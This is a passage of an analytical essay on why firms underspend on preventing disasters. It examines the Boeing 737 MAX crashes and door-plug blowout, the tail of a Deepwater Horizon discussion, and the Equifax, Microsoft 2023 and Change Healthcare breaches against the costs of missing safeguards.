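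BP paid $65bn, which does not fit easily with the view that firms neglect prevention because others bear the loss. Outsiders did bear some of it. None of the 11 dead worked for BP, and taxpayers contributed because BP could deduct much of the cost from its taxable profits. But to avoid a $65bn loss, a $1m cement log would have been worth running if it prevented one disaster in 65,000 uses. BP's managers could not have known the final bill, and they may have counted on the cap. Even if they expected to pay only the $14bn clean-up, preventing one disaster in 14,000 uses would have justified the log. An engineer who had considered the question could hardly have thought the chance smaller than that on a well with this history.

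The cap would matter more to a smaller company, which might also have too few assets to pay the damages it owed. Transocean had a weaker incentive than BP to prevent a blowout. It received 30% of the blame, but the $1.4bn it agreed to pay in federal fines and penalties was only about 2% of BP's bill. That could help explain neglected maintenance in general, but it hardly explains a flat battery, which would have been worth replacing even for a firm that bore only a small share of the loss.

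*Unseen benefit* has some support, because BP's managers could see the cost of each day's delay but not the risk that a day's work would remove. *Misjudged risk* fits the evidence better. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that, in the years before the blowout, spending on safety had not kept up with the move into deep water and the absence of major crises had given the industry a false sense of security. The pressure test is the clearest example. The companies had already paid for it, and it showed a leak, but the people on the rig explained the result away. Two of the Transocean men who discussed the readings, Jason Anderson and Dewey Revette, were among the dead. They had more to lose than BP's shareholders, and are very unlikely to have carried on unless they believed the well was sealed.

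## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were almost new. In each, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not regain control.

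At Macondo, BP's engineers gave up safeguards to save time without estimating the added risk. Boeing's case is unusual because a contract put a price on one safeguard, simulator training for pilots. If the regulator required that training for the new aircraft, Boeing would owe a single customer at least $200m.

Much of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The staff accuse Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, of gambling with the public's safety. The emails and minutes they quote are better evidence than their accusations, although the staff chose what to quote.

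### Why Boeing modified the 737

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told staff that he saw no compelling case for new engines on the 737 and would rather design a new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August, Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737. One industry analyst estimated that an all-new aircraft would cost about $10bn and re-engining the 737 about $3bn.

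The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low on its wheels. The engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In that position, adding thrust pushed the nose up further when the aircraft was at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing's engineers first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings. These proved unsatisfactory, so they turned to software.

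### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When it detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from just one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could pull it back up, but the false reading stayed high, so MCAS pushed down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

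Pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motors, but first they had to diagnose the fault amid several other alarms. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Even flipping the switches might not be enough. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes how the Ethiopian crew flipped them, but the force of the air made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand. The crew turned the motors back on to try to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again.

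In March 2016 the two most senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign of MCAS that let it move the stabiliser further and operate at low speeds, because the aircraft did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts of the system failed. One of the two managers, the chief project engineer, later told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

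Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation, so the safety of the design depended on how quickly they reacted. In a November 2012 simulator test, at least one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

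Regulators classify some failures as catastrophic if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them, and the manufacturer must then build in specific safeguards. According to Aviation Week, Boeing concluded that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds, which helped to put the failure in the less severe "major" category. This assumption therefore helped determine how much prevention the rules required.

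Boeing had some grounds for its four-second assumption. The figure was accepted FAA practice, and an employee who flew one of the simulator sessions reacted faster than the slow pilot, whose response did not prove that most pilots would fail. But the same employee said the question needed more analysis. An airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS could also well be slower than a Boeing test pilot. After the crashes, experts at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, questioned whether regulators and manufacturers had enough real-world data to support such assumptions.

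Boeing engineers recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it.

### Safeguards that Boeing left out

Boeing or its engineers considered several measures that could have made the crashes less likely. The committee's findings include a dollar figure for only one.

| Safeguard | What it would have done | Why Boeing left it out | Cost |
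| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sensor input | Stopped MCAS from acting on one false reading | Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation | No figure, but both sensors were already on the aircraft |
| Synthetic airspeed | Calculated the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed | Cost, and the risk that it would lead to simulator training | No figure |
| Modern crew-alerting system | Helped pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first | Cost, delay and extra pilot training | "Considerable", according to a Boeing presentation |
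| Simulator training | Let pilots practise on the new aircraft | Boeing had promised airlines that they would not need it | At least $1m per aircraft for Southwest Airlines |

A second sensor input would probably have prevented both crashes, because only one sensor was wrong each time. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, an employee raised the danger of faulty readings again, and colleagues discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague said he didn't think so, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS might over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

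After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In 2015, however, Boeing's managers may have expected using the second sensor to add costs, because it would have required new software and testing, and perhaps a new warning for pilots when the sensors disagreed.

Synthetic airspeed was already on Boeing's 787 when an engineer suggested it for the MAX in 2013. It might have helped pilots work out which instruments to trust, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

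The crew-alerting system is the safeguard Boeing had the best case for leaving out. Such systems had been common on newly designed airliners since 1982, and FAA rules required the MAX to meet modern standards for alerts unless this was impractical. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. Keeping the cockpit similar to older 737s also has some safety value, since many pilots fly both. Some experts think the system could have reduced the pilots' confusion, but that does not mean it would have saved them.

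But Boeing's June 2012 presentation suggests that its staff started from the answer they wanted. In it, they proposed asking the finance department for help with "how to structure our cost story" and discussed how to convince the FAA that the safety gain was "not overwhelming". A firm trying to find out whether the system was worth buying would have estimated the gain first.

Simulator training would have helped only if it had covered a false MCAS activation. Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so it might have left MCAS out of a simulator course too.

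### The Southwest contract

Southwest was the first US airline to order the MAX. Under its contract, signed in December 2011, Boeing would take at least $1m off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing between $200m and $391m. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12m to $15m, so the discount would have cut it by about 7–8%.

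The clause was reasonable for Southwest, because an airline has to pay for simulator sessions and take its pilots off the schedule for them. But it also raised the cost to Boeing of any safety feature that might lead the FAA to require training.

Suppose that a new cockpit instrument costs $5m to develop and averts $50m of Boeing's own expected losses. Boeing should clearly add it. But suppose there is also a 25% chance that the FAA will respond by requiring simulator training, which adds at least $50m to the expected cost. The total is then at least $55m, and the instrument is no longer worth adding. The instrument is just as useful as before, and the extra $50m buys no additional safety if the training would not have prevented any accidents.

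Boeing's managers rejected synthetic airspeed partly to avoid simulator training, and the chief project engineer called avoiding it a "design objective". At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

Boeing also rewarded people for keeping training short. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved a computer course that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours. The next month Boeing gave an internal award to the technical pilots who had developed the training. In 2017 the chief technical pilot talked a foreign airline out of giving its pilots simulator training it had asked about. He later told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

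The contract looks like a bad bargain compared with the crashes, which had cost Boeing nearly $19bn by January 2020. Paying Southwest the full $391m for simulator training would have been worthwhile if the training lowered the probability of such a loss by 2.1 percentage points over the life of the fleet. But other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training. If all of the more than 3,600 aircraft on order in March 2017 had carried the same discount, Boeing would have owed at least $3.6bn, and the training would have had to lower the probability by 19 points to justify the payment. A manager who thought the risk was small could have rejected the training at either price. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

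### Delegated certification

Under *delegated certification*, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that a new aircraft's designs and systems meet FAA rules. These employees know the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, but they work for the manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

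The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four of these employees knew about the slow response in the simulator and did not tell the FAA. One agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Another had raised the question of the single sensor within Boeing but not with the FAA. Boeing had no specific duty to report the simulator result, so not all of these omissions broke the rules.

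Boeing also had the MAX certified as a modification of the 1967 design, which let the FAA focus on what had changed. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process correctly, but that the process did not adequately address how the changes would work together.

Experts disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. Those interviewed by a committee appointed by the US transport secretary said it would not have. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have needed modern safety features such as better crew alerts. The engineer is probably right about the alerts. But a new certificate would not necessarily have exposed the problem with MCAS, because the FAA might still have lacked the simulator result and the details of the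 redesign.

The FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS in early 2019. A draft report found that Boeing had broken no rules but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. An aircraft could evidently meet the FAA's rules without having enough safeguards.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing suspected that MCAS had played a role. Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling uncommanded stabiliser movement, but neither named MCAS. Boeing explained it to airlines on 10 November, after they asked.

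In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if MCAS was not fixed, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The agency therefore had an estimate of the harm a fix would prevent before it decided what to do, which is rare.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. One possible reason is that 15 crashes over several decades can look like a small risk over the few months needed for a fix. If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, there would be a crash every two years, or about a 12% chance of a crash in any three months. The FAA's estimate would imply a lower chance in early 2019, because the fleet was still small. But even a 2% chance would be alarming for a new airliner, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

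The FAA says it acted immediately on the information available. At the time, it said it had not grounded the aircraft because it lacked the data to justify doing so. A year after the estimate, the FAA's head of aviation safety told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. So even when the benefit of prevention has been estimated, the people in charge may not be swayed by it.

### Other causes of the Lion Air crash

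The committee also describes failures that Indonesian investigators found by people outside Boeing. The day before the crash, a mechanic had fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that a Florida repair company had rebuilt. He supplied photographs as proof of the repair, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later shut down the repair company after finding that it had failed to keep proper records or show that it had suitable equipment and staff.

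The new sensor gave false readings on its first flight. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

Some commentators blamed the pilots, though inexperience is not an obvious explanation, since the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and better maintenance or reporting might have prevented that crash. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before take-off. Boeing had allowed a single sensor failure to set off MCAS, even though sensors do fail.

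The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and put off the fix until 2020. Its staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert essential to safety, but a working alert might have pointed the earlier crew or the mechanics to the faulty sensor.

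### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet over Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit opening the airline did not use. CBS News reports that eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries. Four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers had removed them during repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and seemingly never put them back, according to Manufacturing Dive. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and investigators never found out who had refitted the plug (Michigan Public, 2025).

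The door plug blowout was a failure of manufacturing rather than design, and the missing safeguard cost almost nothing. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. Boeing had a history of "repetitive and systemic" lapses in its process for removing parts, and the FAA had not made sure Boeing corrected them. These lapses were precursors, like the earlier releases from the blowdown drum at Texas City.

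Boeing had received earlier warnings about the same factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that pressure to meet the production schedule was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson says that when they met, he told the manager the military would have halted production over such problems. The manager allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation, and Boeing went on increasing production.

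The FAA had also tried to make Boeing improve through a settlement that took effect in 2016. The settlement ended 13 enforcement investigations and required Boeing to introduce a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. The settlement was due to expire at the end of 2020. According to the magazine Airways, the NTSB found that in the two years before the door-plug accident, Boeing's system was voluntary, inadequate and not formally overseen by the FAA.

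The NTSB said in June 2025 that Boeing and the FAA had since improved their training and processes but needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025). The FAA has relaxed some of its restrictions since then. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing certify its own finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft every other week, and in October it raised the limit on 737 production from 38 a month to 42, according to Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes*.

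### The criminal case and Boeing's losses

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Boeing later agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the agreement. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case. It argued that a jury might have spared Boeing any further punishment (Fortune, 2025).

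In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1bn. This covers fines, compensation for victims' families and improvements to its own safety and quality, so part of the sum is preventive spending. Boeing may also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, before any jury had decided whether Boeing was guilty. He did so because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) reports that the victims' families lost their appeal in March 2026.

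The fines were small compared with the cost of grounding the aircraft. The $19bn estimate dates from January 2020, when the MAX was still grounded, so it leaves out Boeing's later losses. Airlines lost money too. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, though Boeing later compensated it.

### What Boeing's managers knew

The claim of *adequate spending* is hard to defend for MCAS. The system violated Boeing's own design requirement that it not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive, although Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX met the FAA's rules. If the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was even roughly right, at least one crash was almost certain over the life of the fleet. Using the second sensor would have been worthwhile for Boeing's shareholders alone, even if Boeing had then had to give Southwest the full discount. The case for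 the crew-alerting system is less clear, because nobody has shown how much it would have lowered the risk.

*Loss borne by others* explains part of what happened. Passengers suffered the worst harm, and the 2016 settlement with the FAA initially cost Boeing only $12m. But valuing each of the 346 deaths at $10m gives a total of about $3.5bn, far less than Boeing itself lost. Managers might not have expected to lose so much. They could have assumed that investigators would blame a single crash on the airline or its pilots, and that regulators would not ground the fleet. If so, they underestimated the firm's own costs rather than deciding to ignore other people's.

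*Misjudged risk* fits the design decisions well. Engineers who discussed repeated MCAS activation thought the pilots would cope, and the manager who approved the redesign did not know how MCAS worked. Investors also seem to have underestimated the danger. Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one, even though the existence of MCAS was public by then.

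There is also good evidence for *unseen benefit*. Boeing gave awards for avoiding simulator training and for keeping to the schedule, but nobody would have earned a bonus for preventing a crash. Boeing spent $43.1bn buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it was not short of money. A shortage of cash also cannot explain why MCAS ignored a sensor that was already on the aircraft, although the buybacks may have left too little for testing, as some critics argue.

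None of these explanations fully accounts for the concealment. A manager who gets no credit for prevention will neglect it, but Boeing's employees also withheld information from people who could have insisted on prevention. They described MCAS in a way meant to avoid closer scrutiny, and the company kept delivering aircraft with an alert it knew did not work. In the signal-jamming model, observers expect hidden cuts and allow for them. The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know there was anything to allow for, because they had been told only about the weaker version.

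The Boeing employees who kept information from the FAA may have believed that the MAX was safe and that the FAA would demand expensive training for no good reason. But they expected the FAA to ask for more if it knew more, and by keeping it uninformed they removed the best chance of finding out that they were wrong. Better ways of measuring the benefit of prevention would not have solved this problem. Six years before the first crash, Boeing had already measured how slowly a pilot might respond, and the committee's staff concluded that manufacturers should have to disclose such results.

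## Cybersecurity: breach inquiries and the cost of breaches

Investigators of a refinery explosion or an air crash can rarely say how many other firms took similar risks without an accident. Computer breaches are common enough for researchers to collect thousands of them and compare their costs, which makes cybersecurity a good field for testing the claim that firms chronically underspend on prevention. Inquiries into two large breaches support the claim, but a widely discussed study of breach costs suggests that a typical firm has little incentive to spend more.

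### Equifax in 2017

Equifax collects records of people's debts and sells credit reports to lenders. In 2017 hackers stole from Equifax the personal data of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers, which Americans use to prove their identity. The FTC (2019), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Equifax was alerted to a critical software flaw in March 2017. Its security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. One vulnerable database stayed unpatched until July, when the security team noticed suspicious traffic.

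Two other safeguards had failed in the meantime. Equifax scanned its network for unpatched software, but the FTC says the scan was not set up to cover every place where the flawed software might be. Equifax had also let a security certificate expire, a digital credential that its monitoring equipment needed to detect the stolen data leaving. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring parts of the network that were critical to the business. The staff say the certificate needed to detect the theft had been out of date for 19 months, while the FTC says ten.

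Richard Smith, who had just retired as Equifax's chief executive, told Congress that one person had failed to alert the right teams about the patch. That may be true, but it cannot explain 300 expired certificates. The committee's staff instead blamed unclear lines of authority, which left a gap between the people who wrote security policies and those who ran the systems.

Equifax's total security budget gave little sign of neglect. Kerner (2017), in *Congress Grills Former Equifax CEO Over Data Breach*, reports that the company had spent about $250m on security in three years. Smith said that this was 12% of its IT spending, against a benchmark of 10–14% for financial firms, though those firms could all be spending too little. IT World Canada's *Equifax CEO* quotes him as saying that Equifax had "virtually no focus" on security when he joined 12 years earlier and now had 225 people working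 on it. Equifax, like Texas City, spent about as much as its peers or more and still failed to do basic upkeep.

The investigators did not estimate what the missing measures would have cost. Suppose Equifax had paid ten people $200,000 a year each to confirm that staff had installed every patch and renewed every certificate. This would have added $2m a year, or about 2.4%, to the security budget. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575m in its settlement with regulators. If a breach cost that much, the team would have been worth hiring if it lowered the yearly chance of such a breach by 0.35 percentage points. Equifax disclosed at least four hacks between 2013 and October 2017, so a reduction of that size seems easily achievable.

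Such a team would have checked every system, so the estimate does not rely on hindsight about which one the hackers would choose. Other missing measures would have cost much more. Equifax had not divided its network, so a hacker who broke into one database could reach the rest, and the House staff found that its old, custom-built systems made security especially difficult. Equifax (2026) puts the cost of its later "security and technology" transformation at $3bn, but that includes general modernisation, so it is not the cost of preventing the breach.

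### Who paid for the Equifax breach

The $575m consisted of $300m for a fund to help consumers, $175m for states and territories, and $100m in civil penalties. Equifax also had to pay as much as $125m more into the fund if the first payment ran out. In a separate case, it paid shareholders $149m, according to their law firm, BLB&G.

The breach at first seemed to do Equifax little harm. The company reported that its net income rose by 20% in 2017, to $587.3m, even after $114m of breach costs that its insurers did not cover. In October of that year Senator Elizabeth Warren predicted that Equifax would be "just fine". She argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-129* that the industry's incentives were "completely out of whack". Consumers could not take their data elsewhere, and on average they recovered less than $2 each after a breach. Equifax also earned money from the breach at first,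 because it supplied credit monitoring to LifeLock, whose enrolments had risen tenfold.

Warren was largely right about the consumers but underestimated the penalty. Equifax (2020) reported a net loss of $398.8m for 2019, the year of the settlement. The minimum settlement payment was nearly as large as Equifax's 2017 profit, so its shareholders would have gained from better security even if they cared nothing for the people whose data it held.

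The people affected by the Equifax breach probably lost more than the company paid them. The fund's maximum of $425m comes to about $2.90 each. If each person spent half an hour dealing with the breach and their time is worth $20 an hour, they lost about $1.5bn in total, not counting fraud. The amount of fraud is much less certain. At the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis said that nobody had yet seen evidence of criminals using the data.

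Smith also told senators that investors knew about the risk of a breach and "price that into their value of the company". Investors in Stein's model also allow for hidden cuts when they value a firm, and managers still make them. Equifax's investors could allow for hacking in general, but they could not see which certificates had expired. Unlike the managers in the model, Equifax's senior managers do not seem to have known either. The House staff concluded that the company had failed to fully appreciate its risks, which points to *misjudged risk*. Because of *loss borne by others*, Equifax also lost less from the mistake than everyone did together.

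### Microsoft in 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email held on Microsoft's servers. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account of how this happened is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and outside experts that studied major cyber incidents.

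The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to certify that someone has logged in. Providers replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had automated replacement for its business customers, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand. After that manual work contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no system to alert staff that a key was getting old.

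A separate flaw in Microsoft's software allowed a consumer key to open government mailboxes, which it should not have been able to do. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on the service. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key but still did not know when the review ended.

Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys shows that firms can sacrifice prevention for reliability as well as for profit. An outage is immediate and public, while retiring an old key limits the harm from a theft that may never have happened. For two years the decision would have looked successful, since it removed one cause of outages and produced no visible loss. This is the "grace period" that Repenning and Sterman describe in factories, and it supports *unseen benefit*. Microsoft could have avoided this trade-off by finishing the automation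 it had already built for business customers.

### The finding of a "deprioritized" culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable. It acknowledged that any one of the failings might be understandable on its own, but concluded that Microsoft's decisions pointed to a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

The board could compare Microsoft with similar companies, which the inquiries into BP and Boeing mostly could not do for those firms. It interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of intrusion. Investigators link the same hackers to attacks on Google and others in 2009 and on the security firm RSA in 2011. According to the board, all the other major providers had worked to redesign their systems in response to such attacks. It is therefore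 hard to argue that the missing controls were too expensive or that nobody could have foreseen the need for them. The comparison does not show that Microsoft's total security budget was small, because the board published no budgets for Microsoft or its competitors.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log of mailbox access. Microsoft sold that log only as part of a premium service, so customers who had not paid extra could not have run the same check. Microsoft was therefore charging for a way to detect failures in its own security. A customer might decline to pay, reasoning that keeping intruders out was Microsoft's job.

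The review says that Microsoft's decisions caused "significant costs and harm" to customers around the world, but does not estimate them. Much of the harm from espionage has no market price. A government whose negotiating position leaks before a summit may never learn what it lost, and Microsoft would not have to pay for the loss. *Loss borne by others* is therefore at least as plausible as an explanation here as it is for Equifax.

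Customers also had poor information about the risk. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but corrected the account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft had found and closed the gap.

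### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft disabled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the State Department contacted it. About a week later, it had fixed the software flaw and replaced other keys. It also improved its monitoring for suspicious activity. In July 2023 it agreed to give more customers access to security logs at no extra charge. The board later recommended that this become standard practice across the industry.

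Microsoft took longer to change its managers' incentives. The board had recommended that the company hold senior officers accountable for a public security plan and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. In May 2024 Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards security goals. This addresses *unseen benefit* directly, because executives can now earn something for work that prevents harm. But managers can still meet every milestone in a security plan without making intrusions much less likely, which is the same problem Hopkins identified in safety indicators.

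In 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates emailed all staff telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted that email 22 years later in a report on the company's failure to do so.

### What a typical breach costs

The Equifax and Microsoft breaches are famous because they were so serious. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, Romanosky (2016) looked at more than 12,000 incidents, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. The typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, which was 0.4% of its estimated annual revenue and about as much as it spent on computer security in a year.

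Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compared these costs with what other industries lose to fraud and bad debts, and thought public concern might be excessive. He told Insurance Journal (2016) that a breach may be bad for its victims but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company". On this view, firms spend what their own losses justify, and many may already be spending the right amount for themselves. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

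Romanosky's figures measure only the firm's own losses from a breach, so they don't show that firms spend enough on security. They are equally consistent with breaches also causing losses to others.

The typical cost of a breach is also the wrong figure for setting a budget, because it leaves out rare disasters. If 99 breaches cost $200,000 each and one costs $575m, the minimum Equifax agreed to pay, the typical breach costs $200,000 but the average cost is about $5.9m.

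The difference can reverse a judgement about whether a firm spends enough. Under the Gordon-Loeb model's usual ceiling of 37%, a security budget of $200,000 makes sense only if the firm would expect to lose at least $540,000 a year without it. If every breach cost $200,000, the firm would need to expect 2.7 of them a year, and most firms would appear to be overspending. At an average of $5.9m, a 9% yearly chance of one breach would justify the budget. Neither calculation quite fits a small firm, which would go bankrupt long before it lost $575m.

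Romanosky's study is ten years old, and its data predate the Equifax breach. But losses were still usually small in the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2025. About 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, and each business's most disruptive one cost £1,600 on average. Most of these businesses are small, and many of the attacks were fraudulent emails that did little damage.

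### A breach that stopped other firms from being paid

In February 2024, criminals disabled the systems of Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Change processes the claims that US hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to health insurers, and for weeks many of its customers could not get paid.

UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the hackers had entered through a system without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The company put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1bn for 2024. In a March 2024 American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care. UnitedHealth lent providers roughly $9bn to keep them operating.

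UnitedHealth's own loss was easily large enough to justify the missing control, even leaving aside the great harm to others. Adding the control to every system would have been worthwhile for shareholders even at $100m a year, if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 3.3 percentage points, and the true cost was probably far lower. UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022 and was still updating its older systems. Managers' underestimating the danger of leaving a few of them until later is therefore a more likely explanation than *loss borne by others*.

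The Change breach also shows why average costs across firms can mislead. A similar breach at a hospital would have interrupted only that hospital's income, but Change connected thousands of providers to their insurers. Romanosky's method would record such a breach as a single incident and count only the cost to UnitedHealth.

### What surveys and cost estimates can show

Many businesses lack basic controls. In the UK survey, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, the simplest form of the control that Change lacked. Only 27% had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021. These figures do not prove that the other firms spent too little, because a café whose only computer runs the till has less to protect than a hospital. The evidence of underspending is stronger when a firm with a great deal to lose lacks an inexpensive control, as Equifax and Change did.

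Published estimates of the cost of a breach differ widely. In 2014 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 314 companies in ten countries and put the figure at $3.5m, more than 17 times Romanosky's typical cost. Part of the gap arises because Ponemon reports an average, which a few expensive breaches can raise. Its surveys also cover only companies that agreed to take part. IBM, which has long sponsored the surveys, sells security services and so has more reason to publicise a high figure than a low one, though this does not make the figure wrong.

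Studies of breach costs do not all count the same things. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, compared several of them and listed a law firm's figures for the cost of investigating an incident separately from Ponemon's figures for the cost of the whole breach. Ponemon breaks its figures down by type of cost and by how long the company took to detect and contain the breach. A manager who compares a $200,000 safeguard with the cost of an investigation will value it much less than one who compares it with the cost of the whole breach.

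Romanosky found no evidence at the time that cyber insurers had improved their customers' security, according to a passage reproduced by OODA Loop. He noted that more than 70 insurers offered cyber policies in the US and had an incentive to push customers towards better security. Insurers also see more claims than any single firm does, so they might be expected to know which safeguards work.

### How an attacker differs from corrosion

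If a refinery's owners replace 99 of 100 worn pipes, they remove about 99% of the risk from corrosion. Patching 99 of a company's 100 systems may achieve nothing, however, because a hacker who can test all 100 will find the one that staff forgot to patch.

The next table shows the chance that an intruder finds at least one unpatched system among 100, assuming the intruder picks systems at random.

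| Unpatched systems | Intruder tries 1 | Intruder tries 20 | Intruder tries all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
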